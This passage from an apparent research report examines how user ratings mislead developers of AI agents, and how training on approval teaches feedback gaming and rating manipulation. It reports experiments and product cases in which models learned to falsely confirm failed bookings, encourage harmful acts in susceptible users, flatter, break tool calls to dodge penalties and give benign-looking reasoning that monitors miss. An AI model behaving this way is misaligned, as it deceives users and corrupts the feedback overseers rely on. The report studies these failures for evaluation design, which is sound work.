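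Some respondents probably exaggerated unintentionally. Seven put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. This is weak evidence that learning about a common error helps people correct for it, though staff may have overcorrected or done different kinds of work.

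An agent can also create work for other people that the user never sees. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied work records from 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers became more productive at writing code, but after companies adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review the code, wrote more comments on it and sent a larger share back for changes. A programmer who rates the agent right after using it can honestly report that it did the job quickly, even if a colleague later has to fix the code. The agent's developer would learn more by asking the colleague too.

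### Students and their later grades

Universities have long used student ratings to judge teaching. At the US Air Force Academy, researchers could compare those ratings with how well the students did later. The academy randomly assigns students to calculus professors. All the professors teach the same syllabus and set the same exams, and they share the marking so that a lenient professor can't raise their own students' grades. Every student must then take further courses that build on calculus.

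*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) ranked professors by their student ratings, their students' results in calculus and the same students' results in later courses. Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

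The students may not have misjudged anything they could see. They rated how effectively the instructor had helped them learn "in the course", and those ratings were moderately accurate. They filled in the form before taking the later courses, so they couldn't report how well calculus had prepared them. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught more closely to the exam, while others gave students a deeper understanding that helped them in later courses, but they had no direct evidence.

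These correlations are limited evidence. Professors differed only slightly in their effect on students. A professor one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised their results in those courses by just 5% of a standard deviation. The negative correlation also comes from one subject at one military academy. In an earlier draft covering all subjects, Carrell and West called the ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is a weaker finding than high ratings predicting worse results.

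An AI tutor could produce the same pattern by helping students finish tonight's homework without teaching them how to do next month's. A coding agent could do the same by writing a program that works today but is hard to change a year later. In both cases, the developer would have to wait for the later result before asking users about it.

### Patients who like their doctors

Medicine offers a more alarming but less reliable comparison. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton, Jerant and colleagues examined a national survey of American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Respondents answered four questions about how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and a fifth asking them to rate their care overall. The researchers then looked up which of 36,428 respondents had died by the end of 2006.

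The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death (margin of error 5% to 53%) than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for age, income, illness and other differences. The most satisfied patients also spent about 9% more on health care. Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm.

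The study can't establish that, because nobody assigned patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied. Very ill people may depend more on their doctors and like them more. Fenton and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding people who described their health as poor and had at least three chronic diseases, and the difference in risk grew to 44%. Satisfaction also changes quickly. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2014) found that more than half of respondents had moved to a different quarter of the scale within a year, whereas Fenton and colleagues measured satisfaction once and followed people for almost four years on average. Of the five questions it examined, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly linked to deaths, perhaps because doctors spend more time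 with people who are dying.

Most other research points the opposite way. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies, of which 77% linked better patient experience to safer or more effective care and 22% found no link. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reaches a similarly favourable conclusion.

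These studies are open to the same objection as Fenton's, since good health can make people satisfied. *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival* found that completely satisfied lung cancer patients lived longer than others, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for how healthy the patients felt. Likewise, a user may credit a booking agent for a trip that went well because of good weather.

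The medical evidence therefore doesn't show that pleasing patients harms them, but it does show how hard it is to infer results from satisfaction without random assignment. It also suggests that patients can judge only some parts of their care. They know whether a doctor listened, but few could say whether the doctor chose the right drug. Fenton and colleagues cite a study of frail older people in which satisfaction had no association with the technical quality of their care.

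### Asking again once the result is known

In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers became much less happy with one chatbot after learning what they had bought. The researchers also scored how well each purchase served the shopper. A purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For any other purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

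People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored an average of −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Those who used the chatbot trained on feedback after a simulated result averaged 0.43. Both groups filled in the same rating form on the spot, but their ratings correlated significantly with these scores only for the second group. A developer therefore can't check a form's accuracy once and then rely on it for every later version of an agent.

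Liang and colleagues call their training method *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation*. It works as follows:

1. A language model playing a shopper talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A *world model*, which is a model that predicts what happens next, works out the result, such as whether the television really has the resolution the shopper asked for.
3. The simulated shopper learns the result and then says which of two chatbot services was better.
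4. The developer trains the chatbot on about 10,000 such comparisons.

Without the simulation, the shopper has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making the guess more optimistic. During training on immediate feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while their real results got worse, and the chatbots learned to make false claims about products. The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so raising the shopper's hopes no longer raises the rating.

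Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original model scored 0.44 on average, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43, and the model trained with hindsight scored 0.50.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the world model makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't influence them. That removes the incentive to mislead the shopper, but inaccurate simulations can still train an agent to make bad choices. Suppose bookings succeed 70% of the time through a discount website and 90% of the time directly with the airline, but the world model predicts 95% for the website. A booking agent trained on its simulations would learn to prefer the website, and three times as many of its bookings would fail as if it had booked directly.

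The risk is greatest if the developer simulates the results with the agent's own model. An agent that mistakes "payment pending" for a confirmed booking would probably make the same mistake in the simulation, which would then show the traveller boarding the plane. The shopping experiments mostly avoided this problem because a table of product features determined whether each purchase was suitable, but no such table exists for whether an airline will honour a reservation. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages.

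Real users' hindsight is also incomplete. At the airport, a traveller learns that the seat exists but not that another airline sold a better one for less. In the simulations, telling shoppers part of the result narrowed the gap between their satisfaction and their real results, and telling them everything narrowed it further. A developer could give real users some of the missing information, such as other fares on sale when the agent booked.

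### Questions that users can answer

A developer with no simulation can still get better information by asking users a different question. The programmers in METR's first trial gave useful answers about how long each task took but misleading ones about how much time AI had saved. A similar change of question would work for many other tasks.

| Hard for the user to answer | Easier to answer |
|---|---|
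| Did the agent book your trip correctly? (asked when the agent finishes) | Did the airline have your reservation when you checked in? |
| How much time did the agent save you? | How many minutes did you spend on this, including checks and corrections? |
| Is the code any good? | Did you or a colleague redo any of it within a month? |
| Is your tax return correct? | Has the tax office queried or changed it? |

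A developer can't tell whether twelve minutes spent on a booking is good or bad without knowing how long it would have taken otherwise. The developer can find out by assigning similar errands at random to two agents, or to an agent and to people working alone, and comparing the averages, so no individual user has to imagine the alternative. A tax return that the tax office never queries may still be wrong, so for work beyond users' skill the developer also needs experts to check a sample.

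Paying users for their judgments may lead a traveller to phone the airline before answering, but the traveller still can't know how a different trip would have gone, and a user without an accountant's training still can't judge whether a tax return was done well.

Factual questions also miss things that only the user knows. The airline's records can show that a seat was booked, but not whether a 5 a.m. departure suited the passenger. Hays, who studies patient surveys, notes that patients are the best or only source of information about some important aspects of care. A developer should therefore keep a question about satisfaction, but ask it separately so that a polite closing message doesn't affect the answer about the reservation.

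### What waiting costs

The best time to ask travellers about a flight booking is after they have checked in, but fewer may answer by then. Suppose 84% of an agent's bookings succeed, and three-quarters of the people whose bookings failed don't know it when the agent finishes. If everyone answers immediately, 96% say "good". If the developer waits until everyone knows the result, and disappointed travellers are two and a half times as likely to reply as satisfied ones, only 68% of the replies say "good". Waiting turns a 12-point overestimate of the success rate into a 16-point underestimate.

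Late surveys can still get many replies. *Patient Experience Drivers of Overall Satisfaction With Care in Cancer Patients* used an English survey sent three to five months after hospital treatment, and 65.7% of patients responded. By contrast, about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey of technical workers took part, although METR paid most of its participants. The difference is due more to who was asking and why than to timing, so neither figure shows how much a delay reduces the response rate.

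The delay in the cancer survey also meant that patients who had died in the meantime couldn't describe their care. The organisers checked which patients were still alive before posting the forms. A delayed survey of users may similarly miss an agent's worst failures if the travellers it stranded have deleted the app.

A small random sample best addresses both problems. If the developer picks 200 bookings at random, waits until after the trip and pays enough that nearly everyone replies, the estimated success rate should be within about five percentage points of the true rate. Asking the same people for an immediate rating as well would show how often first impressions were wrong. In the example, one in eight of the travellers who first said "good" would change their answer.

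The remaining drawback is the delay. A company that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would release more than 400 versions before a user who booked a flight three months ahead reached the airport.

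## What do agents learn when user approval is the reward?

When users rate a booking agent before they travel, the agent can raise its ratings by booking more reliably or by sounding more convincing. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell which has happened.

An agent trained on user ratings gives varied replies, and the learning algorithm makes replies like the well-rated ones more common. Feedback gaming can therefore develop without any plan to deceive, as long as the agent occasionally misleads someone by chance and gets a better rating when it does.

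### How a rare false claim becomes a habit

Suppose that after a failed booking an agent admits the failure 99% of the time and confirms the booking anyway 1% of the time. Users give a thumbs-up to 20% of the admissions and 80% of the false confirmations. The developer trains the next version to imitate the replies that got a thumbs-up. False confirmations make up about 4% of those replies, so the next version gives them about four times as often.

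| Rounds of training | Failed bookings that the agent confirms | Thumbs-up rate after failed bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 4% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 72% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 75% |

After five rounds, three-quarters of the users whose bookings failed approve of the agent, and not one more of them has a seat.

Training would favour honesty if enough users discovered false confirmations before rating them. If all of those users gave a thumbs-down, more than three-quarters of users would have to discover false confirmations for admissions of failure to be rated better. Few would discover them before check-in.

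An agent can also raise its ratings by changing what users want, as researchers have seen in simulations, or by avoiding a rating on tasks it is likely to fail, as they have seen in a commercial product.

### Four simulated settings

In an early demonstration of feedback gaming, Williams and colleagues trained a language model on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and repeated four steps:

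1. The model talks to simulated users, who are also language models.
2. The simulated users rate its replies. The researchers label the conversations with especially high ratings "thumbs-up" and those with especially low ratings "thumbs-down".
3. An algorithm called *Kahneman–Tversky Optimization* makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.
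4. The new version of the model talks to more users, and the process repeats until the ratings stop rising.

The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and began from 128,000 different situations, which belonged to four settings.

| Setting | What happens | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as steal or take drugs, and likes to hear support for it | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
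| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim success, discourage the user from travelling, or carry on as if it had not tried to book |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

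Before training, the model almost never behaved badly, except sometimes in the advice setting. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The researchers evaluated the highest-rated version, which a developer would normally choose.

In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so training favoured any reply that avoided mentioning it. One such reply asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather, which could persuade the user to stay at home and so never discover at the airport that there was no booking.

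The result doesn't depend on one model or algorithm. Google's Gemma 2 models also became much more harmful, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues got similar results with a form of *expert iteration*, which trains a model to imitate its own best replies, much as in the worked example.

### Singling out the users who can be misled

Many people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Those they described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest, whom they described as independent, preferred sound advice.

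Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the others properly. The effect hardly weakened as the susceptible share fell. The model also learned to do this when the descriptions of susceptible users did not mention gullibility, so it could use other differences to tell the two groups apart.

The sensible majority can't prevent this, because their ratings mostly teach the model how to reply to people like them. The model earns more approval by treating the two groups differently than by treating everyone well. A booking agent might similarly learn to give false confirmations only to people whose messages suggest they won't check.

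Such behaviour is easy to miss when few users are susceptible. If 2% are, a developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. With 150 conversations, the chance is still 5%. Standard tests may also miss the behaviour. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth, and one for toxic language. The models often scored no worse than before training, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before.

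The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. In the scratchpad, the model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive, so a monitor that searches for admissions of bad intent would find few. The model had not used the scratchpad during training, so rewarding it for approved replies seems to have changed its reasoning as well. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

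### Why filters and safety training fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they did improve the model's scores on the tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

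The second remedy was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. In different versions, the researchers asked this judge whether a conversation was harmful, gave it a list of principles, or had it score harm from 1 to 5. They also tried training the model against the rejected replies instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages did not always help.

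In the booking setting, filtering out obvious deception stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which had become the best way to earn approval. This subtler deception is harder for a judge to recognise, since a question about the weather can be reasonable.

The judge detected much of the harm in the therapy and politics settings, but the model learned to give plainly harmful replies there too, even though it trained only on borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

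A stricter filter might also discard useful ratings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an AI judge can miss the value of a correction a user asked for, so a developer can't assume the judge is right whenever it disagrees with a user.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

The experiments show what an agent learns from ratings it can game, but not how many real users give such ratings, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less than it seems, since a small minority of such users is enough for an agent to learn to give harmful replies.

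For bookings, the assumption is reasonable for almost everyone, because no user can see the tool's error message. The advice setting is less convincing because simulated users who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The conversations were also very short. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so they couldn't test whether longer relationships make manipulation worse.

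Later research gives more reasons for caution about simulated users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites several studies that compare them with people, one of which calls them "unreliable proxies for human users" in tests of agents. The errors could go in either direction, since real travellers might forgive an honest error message more readily than simulated ones, or be more easily fooled by a confident reply.

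Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, since each round would have exposed people to harmful advice. They point instead to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Users should be easier to game than hired evaluators, because an agent usually knows nothing about the evaluator but can learn a lot about a user from the conversation.

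Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots, trained on simulated ratings, also learned to make false claims. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that language models competing for audiences became misaligned, again in simulation. Most evidence from training on real people's approval comes from companies that have done this in their own products.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked in testing

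In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The updated model also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

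A modest change in the weights on accuracy and approval can have a large effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours candour at the lower weight and flattery at the higher one, although neither reply has changed.

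Before the release, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing them with others. Such tests cover thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and how people use the product. The results were good, and so were those of the company's automatic tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

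The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because the new users probably had the same tastes as the old ones, as with new votes on Arena. The testers' doubts were more useful because the testers were judging something else.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday and clearly saw the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over problems of this kind even when A/B tests look good.

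The case doesn't prove that thumbs ratings caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early view was that each change may have contributed. The company still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Biases in what people rate

Meta ran into similar problems with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. The team trained separate models to predict how users would react to a reply, for example with a thumbs-up, and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward.

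One reason was the timing of users' feedback. People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the prediction model gave high scores to flattery. People also seldom reward a clarifying question but do reward the concrete answer that follows, so the model scored long answers above useful questions. The bias came from when users pressed the button, so it could arise even if their judgments were honest and correct.

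Training too hard on any predicted preference can backfire, as it did with the twelfth version. Meta's reward model, which estimates which of two replies people would prefer, rated the new version above the old in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations. For successful versions, the figure was usually between 50% and 65%. But in an A/B test, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. The reward model had also rated the new version higher in only 43.7% of comparisons on conversations from inside the company, a warning sign that Meta now watches for.

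Nie and colleagues now try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. They use predicted thumbs-ups only to help select examples for the model to imitate. These precautions protect engagement, which Meta wanted to increase, but they would not stop a chatbot from learning flattery that keeps people talking.

Agents can also pick up bad habits from sources other than the ratings. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who sees a habit grow during training should therefore check the examples as well as the reward.

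### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from what programmers do with its work, such as whether they keep its edits. In an A/B test, a version trained this way showed small improvements over the previous one. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and it responded 10.3% faster.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer learned to avoid penalties. One involved *tool calls*, the correctly written requests the model must send to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it.

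Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and a broken call scores 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.4 points. An agent scores higher by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below one half. Cursor removed this advantage by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward did not discourage excessive questions. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise, Composer would have made far fewer edits. At Meta, predicted thumbs-ups had undervalued clarifying questions, so a model can learn to ask too many or too few depending on what the developer measures.

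Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores the data. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will not tolerate it, so each attempt alerts the company to a flaw it can fix.

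This argument is good for failures that users run into quickly. A programmer whose agent keeps asking questions can see that no code has appeared. The argument is weaker for a hidden security flaw, because the programmer may keep the edit and Cursor would count it as a success. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but such a flaw may take months to surface.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That is correct, but Cursor's original reward did not meet this condition. In the case of the clarifying questions, the company discovered this through its monitoring. A booking agent would need the same kind of monitoring, since its users can't see a failed tool call and so can't report it.

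### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues studied whether people approve of conversations that may harm them. Besides the 1.5 million conversations in their main study, they examined 563,612 user-rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025. They used an AI classifier to check for three risks. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. It might make moral judgments on the user's behalf, such as declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over personal decisions, for example by writing a break-up message for the user to send.

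Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table compares conversations that the classifier flagged with this average.

| What Claude might distort | Thumbs-up rate when the risk was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

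People who sent a message Claude had drafted sometimes came back to say they regretted it and gave a thumbs-down, but those who had adopted a false belief usually kept believing it and continued to approve. Users can therefore correct their ratings after a bad outcome only if they recognise it as bad.

The low ratings result partly from how the study detected harm. The classifier had only the conversation to go on, so for moral judgments and actions it often relied on the user expressing regret. Someone who writes that they regret following the AI's advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who suffered harm and never mentioned it would not appear in the last column.

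The higher ratings for risky conversations have several possible explanations. People who seek validation may be easier to please, or they may rate more often when pleased. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes that people who give ratings may not be typical users. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't be explained solely by people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

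Some of these conversations may not have been harmful. In one of the paper's artificial examples, an exhausted user who hasn't eaten asks the AI to decide what to do next. One reply orders the user to stop work and eat, while the other gives much the same advice but leaves the choice to the user. The researchers' scheme counts the first reply as disempowering, though many people would find it more helpful than the second.

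Severe cases were also rare. In the main sample, Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Ignoring them in training would still be unsafe, since the simulated therapist learned to treat 2% of its users differently.

Between October 2024 and October 2025, the monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, and the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks also rose. Better models probably explain some of the rise in approval, and changes in who used or rated Claude may have affected both figures. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would have seen improvement and missed the increase in risky conversations.

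Developers often train on a *preference model*, which predicts human preferences, instead of on the ratings themselves. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick among them. Picking from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones, so this preference model neither amplified the problem, as raw approval might, nor corrected it.

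### Do people rate flattery more highly?

An experiment can separate the effect of a reply from the kind of person who asks for it, which the Claude ratings can't do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how people responded to sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI replies about conflicts with other people.

| What people reported | Average effect of sycophantic replies, in rating points |
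|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.08 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.53 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.51 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.38 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.31 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.29 |

People considered the sycophantic replies better, so training on their ratings would favour sycophancy even if every rating were sincere. The replies had their largest effect on what people believed about themselves. Those who viewed AI more favourably became even more convinced that they were in the right, which suggests that an agent could learn to flatter some users more than others.

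Being less willing to reconcile is not always a mistake, because some people are in the right. But the replies reduced willingness to reconcile on average across everyone in the comparison, and a rating of the reply's quality would not reveal that effect.

Flattery should matter less when the task has a result that users can check. Praise for a traveller's taste in hotels won't make up for a reservation that turns out to be missing at check-in. Flattery may matter more when the agent gives advice or has to tell users that their plan is bad. Developers could not rely on whether users return to expose the problem, because people who received sycophantic replies were also more likely to say they would come back.

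## Can truthful elicitation stop an agent from manipulating its raters?

Truthful elicitation methods, such as peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), reward users for reporting what they believe. An agent that hides its failures changes what users believe before they report anything.

Suppose two travellers use the same booking agent, and one gets a seat while the other gets a false confirmation and hasn't found out. Both expect the same reports from other users, so they expect the same reward for each answer, and larger payments wouldn't make their answers differ. Comparing their answers with those of other users doesn't help either if those users read the same false message, because they would all be deceived in the same way and agree with one another.

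### What hidden failures do to the payments

In the booking market, unreliable agents gave 30% of their users a good experience. Suppose these agents start telling users that failed bookings went through, as models trained on simulated users' approval learned to do. Of every 100 users, 70 still have no booking, but 55 of them don't notice. The share who report a good experience rises from 30% to 85%, close to the 90% for a reliable agent.

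A developer who knows about the deception can recalculate the forecasts behind the original peer prediction rule. A user with a good experience should now expect another user to report "good" with probability 0.8953, and a user with a bad one should expect it with probability 0.8929. The gain from honesty is

2 × (0.8953 − 0.8929)² ≈ 0.00001,

compared with 0.116 before. With one dollar as the unit, that is about a thousandth of a cent. The developer would have to multiply the payments by about 870 to make honesty worth one cent. The multi-task rule, which subtracts agreement across different agents, suffers in the same way, and its average payment falls from 6.5 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

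A developer who doesn't know about the deception will keep using the old scores, which pay users more for reporting "good" even after a failure. A user whose booking failed, and who knows that unreliable agents hide most failures, expects a peer to report "good" with probability 0.893. Under the old scores, this user earns an average of 81 cents for "good" and 68 cents for "bad", so reporting honestly costs 13 cents. A user who knows the agent is unreliable, having caught it in a false confirmation, still loses 9 cents by reporting "bad".

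When an unreliable agent hides its failures, its users' average payment rises from 22 to 73 cents, so the deceived users have no financial reason to suspect anything.

Some rules allow for mistaken peers. Liu and colleagues estimate how often peers' reports are wrong and correct the scores accordingly. But this method requires raters' experiences to be independent once the truth is fixed. If an agent books a trip for ten colleagues and sends them all the same false confirmation, their mistakes are not independent.

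### Rating the message instead of the result

Users can also agree with each other without any of them judging the outcome, if they all rely on the same *cheap signal*, a feature that every rater can see at a glance. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) describe students who grade each other's essays by length, formatting and grammatical errors. Users of an AI agent could similarly go by the tone of its closing message or the length of its summary.

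Suppose half of the booking agents sound confident and half sound cautious, and tone is unrelated to whether the bookings succeed. Users who write "good" for the confident agents and "bad" for the cautious ones earn 50 cents each under the multi-task rule, as much as colluders who go by the first letter of the agents' names. If four in five agents sound confident, going by tone still earns 32 cents, compared with 6.5 cents for honest reporting. A user who reports the outcome while the others go by tone earns nothing on average.

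Unlike the alphabet plan, going by tone needs no agreement, since each user only has to take a confident message as a sign of success. Users don't have to rely on the same feature either. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), by the same three authors, accepts that a large class is unlikely to agree on one superficial feature of an essay, but points out that students who combine several would reach similar estimates. Even a meaningless feature would work, such as the essay's first word, an example from *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025).

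Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can guarantee that raters will report on the outcome rather than the agent's tone if the rule has only their reports and no advance knowledge of how their experiences are distributed. Any such rule pays more for some patterns of reports than for others. In some possible market, the outcomes follow a low-paying pattern and the agents' tone follows a high-paying one, and the rule can't tell which is which. Even if both patterns pay the same, raters are better off going by tone, since reading a message takes less effort than phoning an airline to check the outcome. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) concludes that when low-effort signals agree more closely than careful judgments do, peer prediction pays more for worse information.

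A developer who can observe the cheap signal can partly discount it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, do this to catch hired raters who copy their answers from a language model. Their rule is a version of Correlated Agreement, the multi-task rule for ratings with several grades:

1. The developer has a language model answer the same questions as the raters.
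2. The developer rewards a rater for agreeing with a peer on one question.
3. The developer subtracts the rater's agreement with that peer across two different questions, using only questions to which the model gave the same answer.

For booking agents, the closing message would take the place of the model's answer. Among bookings that an agent has confirmed, two users who merely repeat the confirmation agree just as often when they rate different agents as when they rate the same one, so they earn nothing.

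Zhang and colleagues tested the rule by replacing some of the raters in real datasets with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied a language model, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, the new rule scored a genuine rater above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary Correlated Agreement. The ordinary rule could do worse than guessing when the mix of cheats was unfavourable. But on three sets of ratings of offensive comments, the new rule was only one or two percentage points better.

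The rule worked reliably when the developer sampled from the same model the cheats had used, but not always when the models differed. It also can't stop a rater who finds the right answer and then blends it with the copied one. A developer with the agent's log at least knows exactly which message each user read.

Discounting the agent's message removes the reward for repeating it, but a deceived user still doesn't know that the message is false. The developer could still treat the scores as a warning. If nearly all users score close to zero, their ratings contain little information that isn't already in the agent's messages.

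### Paying for agreement with an audit

An audit lets the developer check users' reports against a result that the agent's closing message can't influence. Gao and colleagues propose auditing a random sample of tasks, paying raters for agreeing with the audit on those tasks, and paying a flat amount for the rest. A rater's pay then doesn't depend on what other raters say, so honesty can be the best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues used such a system for peer grading in a large class and report that it worked well over three years.

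The audits must be frequent enough to repay the effort of checking. A user will check if

*p* × *B* × (*a* − *g*) ≥ *c*,

where

- *p* is the share of bookings that the developer audits;
- *B* is the bonus for a report that matches the audit;
- *a* is the chance that the report matches if the user has checked the result;
- *g* is the chance that it matches if the user hasn't checked;
- *c* is what the user's time and trouble are worth.

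The lowest sufficient audit rate is therefore *c* / (*B* × (*a* − *g*)).

In the market with hidden failures, agents confirm 895 of every 1,000 bookings, and 55 of those don't exist. A user who trusts the confirmation is right 93.9% of the time, and one who phones the airline is always right. If the user values the time spent phoning at 50 cents, the audit rate multiplied by the bonus must be at least $8.14 for the call to be worthwhile.

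| Bonus for matching the audit | Lowest sufficient audit rate |
|---|---|
| $10 | 81% |
| $20 | 41% |
| $50 | 16% |
| $100 | 8% |

Larger bonuses reduce the need for audits but don't reduce pay, since honest users who check collect an average of $8.14 per booking in every row. Gao and colleagues leave this cost out of their comparison because they have in mind rewards such as grades, points and badges.

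The more convincing the agent's messages are, the larger the bonus users need before they will check a confirmation. The size of the bonus depends on users' own estimate of how often confirmations are false. If a user estimates 1 in 100, the average bonus has to be $50 instead of $8.14. The developer can lower the required bonus by telling users how many false confirmations past audits have found.

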